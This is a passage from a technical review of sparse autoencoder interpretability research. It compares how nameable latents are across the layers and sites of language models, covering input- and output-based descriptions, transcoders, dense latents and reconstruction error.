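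The researchers used two tests to compare these descriptions with ordinary ones, which are based on text that activates the latent. In the input test, a language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not. The description passes if the first five produce a higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers amplify the latent while the model writes, then do the same with two random latents. A judge model picks which of the three texts matches the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

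Ordinary descriptions did better than output-based ones on the input test but worse on the output test. On the latter, for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly for 49.2% of ordinary descriptions, 56.5% of VocabProj descriptions and 54.9% of TokenChange descriptions. VocabProj did poorly on the output test in early layers and improved gradually with depth, which is consistent with the rise in intervention scores.

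A latent's trigger and effect can differ even when both have good names. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the ordinary and VocabProj descriptions of 100 latents, using only descriptions that passed both tests. The two were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, VocabProj gave a broader version of the same concept, and for another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. For the remaining 13%, the descriptions had no clear relation. One latent in the study fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war", so a complete description of it has to include both.

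Output-based descriptions can also cover latents that ordinary naming tests leave out because they never fire on the test text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took latents that a public site listed as dead and wrote prompts from the tokens each one promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream latents tested, most of which needed only a start-of-text marker and one other token.

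### An opposite result from SAEExplainer

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptions predicted a latent's effect on the output worst in a late layer. The researchers trained a language model to describe a latent from its direction. The model first learned to imitate existing descriptions. It then wrote six candidate descriptions for each latent, and another model wrote texts to match each one. The candidate whose texts activated the latent most strongly became the preferred answer for further training. This second stage did not reward descriptions for predicting the latent's effect on the output.

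One study applied the input and output tests from Gur-Arieh and colleagues at five depths of Gemma 2 9B. Scores on both tests peaked at 30% depth and dipped at 50%. From 70% to 90% depth, the input score stayed above 80%, while the output score fell to its lowest value.

| | Intervention scoring | SAEExplainer's output score |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the description | Tokens that become likelier when the latent is altered | The latent's direction, with training that rewards activation |
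| Text tested | Up to eight tokens after passages that activate the latent | Continuations of open-ended prompts such as "I think" |
| Measure | Gain in the description's log-probability | How often a judge picks the right text out of three |
| Strength of the alteration | Matched by KL divergence | Matched by KL divergence |
| Width of the dictionaries | About 131,000 | About 16,000 |
| Late layers | Scores rise | Lowest score at 90% depth |

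The results probably differ mainly because the descriptions come from different sources. Paulo et al. test whether a description of a latent's effect predicts that effect. He et al. test whether a description chosen because it predicts what the latent fires on also predicts the effect. If many late latents fire on one thing and promote another, Paulo et al.'s score can rise while He et al.'s falls.

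The results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues support this reading, because their projection-based descriptions improve with depth on the same three-way test. The comparison is imperfect because they used a smaller model and a different judge. There is also a hint in a layer-12 experiment in *SAEExplainer*, where He and colleagues varied the number of candidate descriptions per latent from two to ten. With more candidates, the final descriptions got better at producing text that activates the latent, but the output score fell. They interpret this as a trade-off between describing the trigger precisely and capturing the latent's broader meaning.

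The late fall in the output score may also occur only in the last few layers. In the main comparison on Gemma 2 9B, the score is 71.0% at layer 20 and 72.3% at layer 31, about three quarters of the way through the model. Each figure comes from 300 latents, so the margin of error is about five percentage points. If the training settings were comparable, most of the fall must come between layer 31 and layer 37, the deepest tested. Llama 3.1 8B shows no sign of a fall either, with scores of 76.0% at layer 15 and 77.0% at layer 25, but layer 25 is only about 80% of the way through the model.

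The high input score fits less well with the idea that late latents only look unnameable because their triggers are hard to describe. At 90% depth, SAEExplainer still produces a passing description of the trigger for more than four latents in five. But the input test is lenient. A single active token in the five sentences can be enough to pass if the unrelated sentences don't activate the latent at all. He et al. also report a stricter measure, the fraction of sentences in which the latent reaches half of its highest recorded activation. At layer 31, the input score is 84.3%, but this fraction is only 54.5%. Many descriptions evidently identify roughly the right text without capturing what activates the latent strongly.

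### How many latents promote a recognisable set of tokens?

None of these tests measures the share of latents with a nameable effect. The closest estimate comes from *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026), which uses only the weights of the model and the dictionary. It applies the same projection as VocabProj and checks whether the ten tokens a latent promotes most form a coherent group. To pass, the ten tokens must be spelled alike and have similar embeddings, and the scores of the top 100 tokens must be concentrated on a few of them. One latent that passes, at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, promotes "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust".

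Each of the three cut-offs is the median of all latents at a layer two thirds of the way through the model. That choice largely fixes the overall level. At the calibration layer no more than half of the latents can pass, and if the three criteria were independent, one in eight would. Liu and Deng also tried looser and stricter cut-offs:

| Model | Loose (25th percentile) | Main (median) | Strict (75th percentile) | Change with depth at the main cut-off |
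|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 50.4% | 24.0% | 9.9% | High, then low, then high again |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.5% | 25.6% | 10.0% | High, then low, then high again |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4% | 20.8% | 6.9% | From near zero to over 50% at the last layer |

The share ranges from a tenth to a half depending on the cut-off, but the shape of the curve hardly changes. Within this range of cut-offs, the ranking of each model's layers correlates at 0.95 or more with the ranking at the main cut-off. Llama 3 70B's judgements of whether the top five tokens shared a meaning agreed well with the classification (Cohen's $\kappa$ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the sample contained only latents that met all three criteria or none, so the borderline cases are untested. The spelling criterion also excludes latents that promote words related in theme but not in spelling, such as "lion" and "tiger".

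All three models have more of these latents near the end than in the middle, but only the Gemma models also have many near the start. Gemma 2 embeds and scores tokens with the same matrix, so a latent that detects a word in the input will also appear to promote that word. Llama uses separate matrices, which lets us distinguish the two roles. Liu and Deng compared the input embeddings with what each Llama latent reads, and found that the share of latents matching a coherent group of tokens was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the model.

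Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separated the roles in Gemma by intervening. They sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and listed the 20 tokens that each one promotes most according to the projection. A latent's input score is the fraction of the tokens it fires on most strongly that are also on this list. For its output score, they amplify the latent after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculate

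$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

before and after, where $p$ and $r$ are the probability and rank of the best-placed token on the list and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in $P$. For a highly ranked token the bracket is close to 1, so the score is roughly the gain in that token's probability.

In the first half of both models, input scores tend to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third the pattern reverses, and in between both scores are low. Few latents score high on both. One latent at layer 8 fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent at layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero. Amplifying it by the right amount produces a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. So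 the early Gemma latents that Liu and Deng's projection picks out are probably mostly input detectors, while the late ones do promote their tokens.

The near-zero input scores in late layers are consistent with SAEExplainer's 80%. Arad and colleagues measure whether a latent fires on the same tokens it promotes, while SAEExplainer's input score measures whether a description can be used to generate text that activates the latent. A latent that fires on "the" and promotes "magnetic" would score zero on the first measure but could easily pass the second.

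### Is it only nearness to the output?

Late effects could be easier to describe simply because less happens to them before the output. Paulo and colleagues themselves suggest this as the likely reason that intervention scores rise with depth. If a latent with direction $d$ and activation $a$ is added to the stream after layer $l$, the next-token scores change by

$$\Delta\text{logits} = a\,d\,W_U + \sum_{m>l}\big(\Delta\text{Attn}_m + \Delta\text{MLP}_m\big)\,W_U,$$

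leaving out rescaling. The first term is the direct effect, which the projection describes. The sum is the effect through later layers, which respond to the changed stream. After the last layer the sum is empty, so a list of promoted tokens is a complete account of what the latent does. At layer 5 of a 42-layer model, the list may leave out most of it.

An early latent can therefore have a simple role that none of these tests would detect. Liu and Deng give evidence of one such role, directing the next layer's attention. They calculated how each latent would distribute attention over all latents in the dictionary if it determined what a token looks for. In Gemma 2 9B, 54% of latents would give over 95% of their attention to ten others in at least one head, compared with 10% in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing such a latent changed the real attention pattern far more than removing a comparison latent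 did. In the Gemma models, latents without a coherent group of tokens generally have stronger links to attention than those with one. A low output score in the early or middle layers is therefore poor evidence that a latent has no describable function.

But nearness to the output can't fully explain the late scores, because random latents are just as near and still have no describable effect. The matched KL divergence also rules out that late latents score higher only because they change the predictions more. Comparisons within late layers support this. Arad and colleagues counted how many of a latent's own 20 tokens appeared in text the model generated while they amplified the latent. In the later layers of both models, the average was about 0.8 per text, but among the latents with the highest output scores it was between 1.1 and 1.4.

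Liu and Deng report a much larger difference within layers. At layer 40 of Gemma 2 9B, removing a latent with a coherent group of tokens changed the score of its top token by a median of 7.1, while removing a comparison latent from the same layer changed that token's score by 0.03. The design explains some of this gap. They tested each coherent latent where its activation peaks, but the comparison latent only had to be active at the same token and have a direction of similar length. It may have been much less active, and there was no reason to expect it to affect that token. Still, the overall change in the model's predictions was also several hundred times smaller for the comparison latents, so being close to the output does not by itself give a latent a strong effect.

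The controls make it credible that many late latents have learned, describable effects. They don't show that such latents are more common in late layers than in early ones, because the same tests would miss an early latent whose effect passes through many later steps. None of these studies counted, layer by layer, the latents that can be named by either their trigger or their effect. Kissane and colleagues' count in GPT-2 Small comes closest, because their raters could see which tokens each latent promotes. The share the raters judged interpretable still fell with depth, but they required a clear pattern in the activating text, so a latent with a simple effect and a confusing trigger would have failed.

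## Do the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs differ?

In published tests, the residual stream scores slightly higher than MLP outputs, and attention outputs scored lowest in the largest comparison of all three sites, which used Gemma 2 9B. Most of the published figures are average or median scores rather than the share of latents that can be named. Differences between the sites could also affect the scores even if every layer's computation were equally easy to name.

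### What the residual stream inherits

The residual stream keeps much of what earlier layers have added, and this alone can raise its nameable share above that of a single block's output. Suppose every layer adds 10 nameable latents and 10 unnameable ones, and the nameable ones stay in the stream for four layers while the others last for only one. The nameable share of what each layer adds is 50%, but in the middle of the model the stream holds 40 nameable latents and 10 unnameable ones, a share of 80%.

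Easily named latents may well persist across more layers than others. Cho and colleagues found that single-word latents in GPT-2 Small carry over from layer 0 to layer 1 better than the rest, though this result covers only one pair of layers in one model.

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, measured how widely latents spread across layers. They trained a single TopK dictionary on the residual stream of every layer, treating each layer's activation as a separate example, so the same latent can be active at several layers. For latent $j$ on token $t$, they calculated the fraction of its total activation that falls at each layer $l$:

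$$P(l \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,l})}{\sum_{l'} h_j(x_{t,l'})},$$

where $h_j(x_{t,l})$ is the latent's activation at that layer. The variance of $l$ under this distribution is zero if the latent is active at only one layer, and it grows as the activation spreads out.

Over all the tokens on which a latent fires, the average variance in the layer where it fires was 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents together, and it tended to be higher in larger models. The same latent can therefore fire at a wide range of layers. But on a single token, the average variance was only about 1% to 10% of its value over all tokens. These percentages are ratios of variances, not shares of latents.

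The variance of the layers at which a latent is active can differ depending on whether it is computed over all tokens or for each token separately. A hypothetical latent that fires at layer 2 on half of its tokens and at layer 8 on the other half has a variance of 9 over all tokens but zero on each one. Another that is equally active at every layer from 2 to 8 on every token has a variance of 4 in both cases. In a sample prompt, most of the activity was confined to single layers, although Lawson and colleagues had expected latents to switch on at a token and stay on in later layers.

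The low ratios can still be consistent with some latents persisting across several layers. In a 24-layer model with latents spread evenly over the layers, the total variance is about 48. Multiplying this by ratios of 75% and 5% would give an average variance of 1.8 on a single token, close to the 2 of a latent that stays equally active for five layers. A TopK dictionary can also drop a latent that is still present, because it keeps only the 32 strongest.

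*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) cites earlier work by Balagansky and colleagues in which dictionaries on nearby layers of the residual stream learned very similar latents, while those on nearby MLPs learned disjoint sets. An average over all layers therefore counts many residual-stream latents several times but most MLP latents only once. If the recurring latents are unusually easy to name, the residual stream's average will be too high for a fair comparison with the MLPs.

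A block's output may also contain only part of a feature. *Llama Scope* suggests that this is why its residual-stream dictionaries reconstruct activations better than those at other sites. If several layers each write a small part of a feature, a dictionary trained on one block's output gets only a weak, noisy version of it, while the residual stream contains the sum. The same effect could make block-output latents harder to name, but *Llama Scope* doesn't test this because its naming scores cover only residual-stream latents.

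### Three sites in Gemma 2 9B

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) has the largest comparison of all three sites. It compares three dictionary designs, using dictionaries with about 131,000 latents trained on each site at layers 9, 20 and 31. For the human ratings, the researchers picked three dictionaries for each combination of site, layer and design, those with L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150. Five raters each judged one latent from each of these 81 dictionaries, in random order.

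With only five ratings per dictionary, a dictionary's true share of nameable latents could be as low as 57% even if all five ratings were yes. Pooling the 405 ratings by site gives 135 per site, which would estimate the difference between two sites to within about 12 percentage points. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues used the ratings to compare the three designs, which scored about equally, and did not report them by site.

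Simulation scores appeared lowest for attention outputs among the sites, and for layer 20 among the layers. The scores cover 1,000 latents from each of 154 dictionaries, with five or six sparsity levels for each combination of site, layer and dictionary design. Gemini Flash, a Google language model, wrote a description of each latent from passages and the latent's activations on them, then used the description to predict the activations on those same passages.

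With roughly 50,000 latents per site, sampling error is negligible, but the groups may differ in more than their site. Each group pools dictionaries of very different sparsity, and the mix may differ between sites. If the attention dictionaries were denser on average, their scores might be lower for that reason. The effect is probably small, since Zhang and Wang found little relationship between L0 and naming scores in most of the dictionary groups they examined.

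A bigger problem is that Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored a baseline dictionary with random weights only for the residual stream at layer 20. Its average correlation was clearly above zero, though much lower than for trained dictionaries. If random directions in attention outputs score lower than random directions in the residual stream, part of the gap between the sites doesn't come from the latents that the dictionaries learned.

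An earlier study by much of the same team had a better design for comparing sites but too few ratings. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues collected human ratings of 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma 7B, divided equally between the three sites. The raters did not know which site a latent came from, so their expectations about a site could not influence them, except with Gemma 7B's attention latents, which they judged separately after a technical problem.

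That leaves 50 ratings per site for the Pythia model and 64 for the Gemma model. With 50 ratings per site, the margin of error on the difference between two sites is about 20 percentage points, so only a very large difference would be detectable. The main results pool the sites because the study's purpose was to compare a new dictionary design with the standard one.

### Residual stream and MLP outputs in Llama 3.1 8B

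In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features*, Paulo and colleagues compared dictionaries on the residual stream and the MLP outputs of Llama 3.1 8B. (They give the width of these dictionaries as 262,000 latents in one place and 65,000 in another.)

| Site | Median fuzzing score | Middle half of fuzzing scores | Median detection score | Middle half of detection scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
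| Residual stream | 0.81 | 0.71–0.86 | 0.83 | 0.68–0.85 |
| MLP output | 0.79 | 0.69–0.86 | 0.79 | 0.64–0.85 |

Residual-stream latents have a higher median score than MLP latents on both fuzzing and detection, but the two distributions overlap almost completely. The difference in nameable share depends on the threshold. At a fuzzing threshold of 0.79, half of the MLP latents pass, compared with about 55% of the residual-stream latents if scores are spread evenly between the quartiles. At a detection threshold of 0.79, the same calculation gives 50% for MLP latents and about 57% for residual-stream latents.

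The difference disappears at a stricter threshold. The upper quartiles are the same at both sites, so a quarter of the latents from either site score at least 0.86 on fuzzing, and a quarter score at least 0.85 on detection. The residual stream's advantage comes from latents with middling and low scores.

Paulo and colleagues based their comparisons on samples of about 500 latents. If each site contributed that many, the margin of error on a difference between two shares is about six percentage points. The estimated five-point gap on fuzzing is within that margin, and the seven-point gap on detection is only just outside it.

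They report the same ordering for Gemma 2 9B, but give no scores for its MLP outputs. The MLP-output dictionaries for that model are also less sparse than residual-stream dictionaries of the same width, averaging 47 active latents per token compared with 39. *CE-Bench* found no difference between the sites at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, although its scores depend only on the latents that respond most strongly.

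The choice of site also affects the score much less than the choice between neurons and a trained dictionary at a single site. Paulo and colleagues scored Llama's own neurons, counting only the 32 most active on each token, and found a median fuzzing score of 0.55, the same as for an untrained dictionary. A trained dictionary scores about 0.25 higher, which is more than ten times the difference between the residual stream and the MLP outputs.

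### Why attention latents may need their source tokens

Attention output latents may score low because the usual tests leave out the information needed to understand them. An attention latent can fire on one word because of another word much earlier in the text.

For example, Kissane and colleagues found an induction latent for "board" in a small two-layer model. In the text "blackboard: shared black", it fires on the second "black" because "board" followed the first one. In other texts it could fire on "chalk" after an earlier "chalkboard", or on "key" after "keyboard", so someone who looks only at the tokens it fires on would see a list of unrelated words.

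Direct feature attribution, a method that Kissane and colleagues use, recovers the missing information. Before its activation function, an attention latent's encoder takes a weighted sum of the heads' outputs, which are themselves weighted sums of value vectors. If we hold the attention weights fixed, the latent's input therefore splits exactly into one contribution from each source token:

$$f_i^{\text{pre}}(t) = \sum_{s \le t} c_s, \qquad c_s = \sum_k A^{k}_{t,s}\; w_{i,k}\cdot v_{k,s}.$$

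Here $A^k_{t,s}$ is head $k$'s attention from token $t$ to token $s$, $v_{k,s}$ is the value vector at token $s$, and $w_{i,k}$ is the part of the latent's encoder that applies to head $k$. The formula omits bias terms.

Suppose, using invented numbers for a single head, that 80% of the attention from the second "black" goes to "board", where the dot product $w \cdot v$ is 5, and the other 20% goes to tokens where it is 0.5. The contributions are 0.8 × 5 = 4 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so "board" supplies about 98% of the latent's input. The latent is easy to name if the describer is shown these contributions.

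In the real model, one head accounts for 94% of the variance in this latent's input. "Board" source tokens account for most of the variance over all activations, and more than 99.9% when the activation is above 5. Kissane and colleagues also tried to disprove the latent's name with a sentence about fingernails on a chalkboard that stopped after "chalk". The model confidently predicted "board", but the latent did not fire. It fired once they added an earlier "chalkboard" to the sentence.

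Their search of a million tokens found 68 places where the pattern occurred but the latent stayed inactive. In these places "board" was clearly not the right next token, often because a stronger repetition in the text pointed to a different one. When they removed the latent, 82% of the resulting increase in the model's prediction error came from places where "board" was the correct next token. So a precise name fits both the latent's trigger and its effect, though the tokens where it is active would not reveal that name on their own.

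Source tokens also help with other kinds of attention latent. One in the same model is active in questions that begin with "Which" and promotes the question mark. For activations above 2, "Which" tokens account for more than 95% of the variance. Another is active throughout texts about pets, and words such as "dog" and "canine" account for over 90% of the variance above the same threshold. A describer could probably name both latents from a long enough passage, but a short excerpt might cut off the word "Which" or the mention of a dog.

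Kissane and colleagues looked for more latents like the "board" one by selecting those that come mainly from the same head. They found 586, about 5% of the live latents in the dictionary. Of these, 450 passed an automatic test for completing a repeated sequence, compared with three of 500 latents to which that head contributes little. So at least about 4% of the latents in this model are of this type. People who were shown the source tokens rated 83% of a sample of 30 latents from the dictionary as interpretable. Even if every latent of this type became unnameable without the source tokens, that share would fall only to about 79%. A large gap between attention outputs and the other sites would require other latents that depend on distant tokens to become unnameable too.

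Direct feature attribution holds the attention weights fixed, so it identifies the tokens that supplied the information but doesn't show why the head attended to them. For the "board" latent, it highlights "board" but not the repetition of "black" that caused the head to attend there. A describer still has to notice the repetition in the text.

Kissane's raters could see the source tokens when they counted nameable attention latents in GPT-2 Small, but Gemini Flash was given only the passages and activations when it scored Gemma 2 9B. Its low scores for attention outputs may therefore reflect missing information. He, Wang and colleagues raised a similar doubt about their falling attention scores in Pythia-160M. We also can't compare the GPT-2 Small shares directly with residual-stream results, because the source tokens gave Kissane's raters extra help. Scoring the same attention latents with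 and without their source tokens would show how much this information affects the scores.

### Does a low MLP score reflect the site or the dictionary?

For MLPs, scores rise considerably when a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input, replaces an ordinary dictionary. For the transcoder comparison, Paulo and colleagues trained both on the same models and text, with the same number of latents and the same number active per token. They also introduced a version with a skip connection, which adds a linear map straight from the input to the output:

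$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

The linear map models the part of the MLP's behaviour that doesn't require latents. The table gives the average scores for ordinary dictionaries and skip transcoders.

| Model | Active latents per token | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6% → 86.4% | 70.2% → 80.9% | 0.28 → 0.47 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8% → 86.9% | 67.2% → 81.1% | 0.30 → 0.42 |
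| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4% → 89.5% | 72.7% → 83.8% | 0.35 → 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2% → 85.7% | 71.7% → 79.4% | 0.34 → 0.44 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5% → 84.6% | 75.8% → 79.6% | 0.35 → 0.44 |

The skip transcoder scores higher in every comparison. The fuzzing and detection averages come from 500 latents each, so even the gain of about four percentage points in Gemma 2 2B is probably real. The simulation averages come from only 50 latents. Transcoder scores also vary less, and their descriptions remain more accurate on passages where the latent is only weakly active.

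Most of the gain comes from reading the MLP's input instead of its output, since the skip connection adds little. In Pythia-160M with 32 active latents, a transcoder without the skip connection scores 85.4% on fuzzing, only a point below the version with it.

A transcoder's latents fire on patterns in the MLP's input, which is the residual stream after a rescaling step. Fuzzing and detection test how well a description captures when a latent fires, so the transcoder's higher score might partly reflect the site it reads from. If that were the whole explanation, ordinary residual-stream dictionaries should beat ordinary MLP dictionaries by a similar amount. In Llama 3.1 8B they lead by only 0.02 on fuzzing and 0.04 on detection, while the transcoder's gains in the table range from about 4 to 15 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the models and training differ, but it suggests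 that training a dictionary to predict the MLP's output also helps.

The gain is smallest in Gemma 2 2B, the largest model tested, at about four points. That is similar to the gap between the residual stream and the MLP outputs in Llama 3.1 8B, so a transcoder might be enough to close that gap in larger models. However, Paulo and colleagues did not include residual-stream dictionaries in the comparison. They also don't state which layers the naming scores come from. Their separate tests of reconstruction and other properties cover layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 of Gemma 2 2B and every second layer of Pythia-160M and Llama 3.2 1B.

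A higher score for the latents doesn't mean that more of the MLP's computation has a name, because whatever passes through $W_{\text{skip}}$ belongs to no latent and is left out of both the numerator and the denominator of the nameable share. The same latents can also be reported under a different site. Adding the identity matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$ turns a transcoder for the MLP into one for the residual stream, since the stream after the MLP is the MLP's input plus its output. This leaves the latents, their names and their scores unchanged.

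### Dictionaries for a matched comparison

Two public collections would allow a fairer comparison. The *Llama Scope* dictionaries and transcoders come in the same two widths at every site, with about 50 latents active per token. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides similar sets for five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For every layer and all three sites, it includes dictionaries with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents and target L0s of 10 and 100. It also includes transcoders with the same widths and targets, with and without a skip connection. Researchers could compare all three sites in one layer, then check whether a transcoder changes the result for the MLP.

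The attention results from *Gemma Scope 2* and *Llama Scope* would not be directly comparable, because *Gemma Scope 2* reads attention outputs before the output matrix $W_O$, while *Llama Scope* reads the output of the whole attention layer. The rescaling also differs between sites within *Gemma Scope 2*, which takes MLP outputs after a normalisation step and attention outputs before one.

Comparing sites at equal L0 could also put the residual stream at a disadvantage. With only ten latents per token, a dictionary on the stream has to summarise what all the earlier layers have added, while one on an MLP output only has to describe what one MLP adds. The stream's latents may therefore be broader and their descriptions vaguer. If the sites rank in the same order at an L0 of 10 and an L0 of 100, this is unlikely to explain the ranking.

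## Does any layer or site hold most of the computation that resists naming?

The published evidence doesn't show that any layer or site holds most of the computation that resists naming. The share of nameable latents isn't enough to locate that computation, because it gives every latent equal weight, regardless of how often the latent fires or how much it affects the output. It also leaves out the part of each activation that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct.

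In a hypothetical dictionary of 1,000 latents, 950 are named and each fires on 2% of tokens, while the other 50 are unnamed and each fires on 50%. An average token activates 950 × 0.02 = 19 named latents and 50 × 0.5 = 25 unnamed ones. The unnamed latents are 5% of the dictionary but 25 of the 44 latents active on an average token.

The same formula gives both results, with different weights:

$$\text{weighted share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in N} w_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

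where $N$ is the set of nameable latents and $w_i$ is the weight of latent $i$. With equal weights, the nameable share in the example is 95%. If the weight is the latent's firing rate, the share is 19/44, or 43%. The weight can also be the latent's effect, meaning how much the model's loss (its next-token prediction error) rises when the latent is removed. If removing a named latent raised the loss ten times as much as removing an unnamed one, the effect-weighted share would be over 99%. The two weightings can therefore point in opposite directions.

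No one seems to have published either weighted share for every layer of a model. The closest work is Zhang and Wang's comparison of latents by dominance. In the dictionaries they tested, the ten latents that fire most often supply a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some dictionaries over 30%. The most dominant quarter of latents scored only about two percentage points below the rest on their ranking test, so giving all the weight to that quarter would hardly change the average. But a quarter of a dictionary is thousands of latents, so it could include a few very active ones that nobody can name without much effect on its average.

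### Dense latents

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* examines dense latents in the 16,000-latent Gemma Scope dictionaries on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. The paper counts a latent as dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens.

To test whether dense latents are an accident of training, the researchers trained a dictionary on layer 25, the model's last, and removed from the activations every direction that its dense latents spanned. A new dictionary trained on what remained had almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the density seems to come from the residual stream itself. Many dense latents also form pairs with nearly opposite directions, so each pair represents one line.

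The researchers then used automated tests to sort the latents into types:

| Type | What the latents track | Test | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size | Sentence and paragraph latents mainly before layer 10, the rest throughout |
| Meaningful word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Word class predicts firing with an area under the ROC curve above 0.75 | Early layers |
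| Context-binding | Whichever topic is current in the text | Amplifying the latent shifts the topic as expected in over 75% of cases where it shifts | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with almost no direct effect on next-token scores | Alignment above 0.2 with the ten weakest output directions | Mainly the last layers |
| Alphabet | Next tokens that begin with a particular letter | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or suppressed tokens share a first letter | Dense only in the last layer |

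There is also usually one pair that reconstructs the direction in which the activations vary most. These types cover fewer than half of the dense latents.

Standard labelling would miss some of these types even though they have clear names. One alphabet latent at layer 25 fires on 16% of tokens, which would look like a random assortment to a describer, but 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. A position latent is equally hard to recognise from short excerpts that leave out the start of the paragraph. Removing some nullspace latents showed that they control how uncertain the model's prediction is. Others had a negligible effect on uncertainty, so being a nullspace latent doesn't guarantee a name.

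Context-binding latents are harder to name. When a language model described one layer 12 latent using passages from a single text, its descriptions were specific but differed between texts. The latent seemed to be about a fantasy book series in one text, and about childhood trauma or a rock band in others. When the passages came from different texts, the descriptions were vague, for example that the latent was about references to specific named things.

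To test whether such latents track the current topic, the researchers amplified one latent of an opposite pair while Gemma continued a passage. A judge model was asked which latent's activating passages the continuation resembled more. For the 11 most responsive pairs, the judge was unsure in 2% to 5% of cases when the activating passages came from the text Gemma was continuing, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. "Marks one of the two current topics" may describe such a latent's role correctly, but it doesn't predict which tokens will activate it in a new text, so the latent is unnameable by a standard based on predicting activations.

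The researchers suspect that some latents in the unexplained majority are noisy sums of many sparse features. Others may mix several genuine dense directions, because latents that are nearly always active together can rebuild the same activations in many combinations.

A change in training could also hide dense latents without making the computation clearer. McDougall and colleagues trained *Gemma Scope 2* with a penalty on latents that fire very often. If dense directions belong to the residual stream, their content should remain, either split among sparser latents or left in the reconstruction error.

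### Latents with the largest effect

Ranking latents by their effect on the output can mislead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) trained dictionaries on the middle layers of ten models and measured how much the loss rose when each latent was set to zero. In five of the models, 43 to 48 of the 50 latents with the largest effects had no counterpart in a second dictionary trained from a different random start. Among 50 latents chosen at random, only 19 to 27 would have had no counterpart.

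The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few positions in the text, often including the first token. Because of them, a single direction, the first principal component, accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in these layers. A TopK dictionary can reconstruct this component from several latents that point only partly along it, as long as the parts that point in other directions cancel out.

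For example, suppose the component lies along the first axis, and two latents have directions (0.28, 0.96) and (0.28, −0.96). If both have an activation of 10, they add up to (5.6, 0). Removing the first latent leaves (2.8, −9.6), which introduces a sideways error of 9.6. Removing a latent can therefore do a lot of damage even if the latent doesn't represent anything in the text. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top latent's contribution, and this reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage.

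These partly aligned latents make up about 1% of the live latents but account for 2 to 66 times that share of the total effect. They also affect naming scores. For Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan described the 100 latents with the largest effects and tested whether the descriptions predicted activation. The area under the ROC curve was 0.551, barely above chance. When they removed the first principal component before training the dictionary, it rose to 0.732. When the describing and scoring models swapped roles, the rise was smaller, from 0.669 to 0.743.

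So a low effect-weighted share can result from how a dictionary splits one dominant direction. The correction doesn't always raise naming scores, which fell for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, two models where the problem is milder.

### What the dictionaries leave out

The reconstruction error belongs to no latent, so even a dictionary with a name for every latent could leave much of the computation unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues measured this error in two ways for the middle layers of the Gemma 2 models. Unexplained variance was roughly the same for the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs. But replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction raised the loss most for the residual stream.

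They suggest this is because all later layers depend on the stream, while a single block adds only a small part of it. Suppose the stream's variance is 100, an MLP output's variance is 4, and both dictionaries leave 20% unexplained. The error is then 20 in the stream and 0.8 in the MLP output, so later layers receive an error 25 times as large from the stream's dictionary.

The greater rise in loss reflects how much the model depends on the residual stream, and it includes errors in everything that earlier layers have written there. It therefore doesn't mean that the residual stream is less nameable. It also doesn't measure the latents the dictionary did find, and residual-stream latents score slightly higher on naming tests than MLP latents.

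Some of the error may consist of latents that the dictionary had no room for. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by predicting the error from the activation itself. They looked for the matrix $B$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Bx - (x - \hat{x})\rVert^2,$$

where $x$ is the activation and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. If a dictionary lacks a latent for a direction $d$ of length 1, and $d$ is perpendicular to the other directions, the missing part is $(d \cdot x)\,d$. This is a linear function of $x$, so $B$ can capture it.

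Across the Gemma dictionaries tested, 15% to 72% of the variance in the error was linearly predictable. This share was lower for wider dictionaries, as expected if they are missing fewer latents. The size of the error was more predictable, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained.

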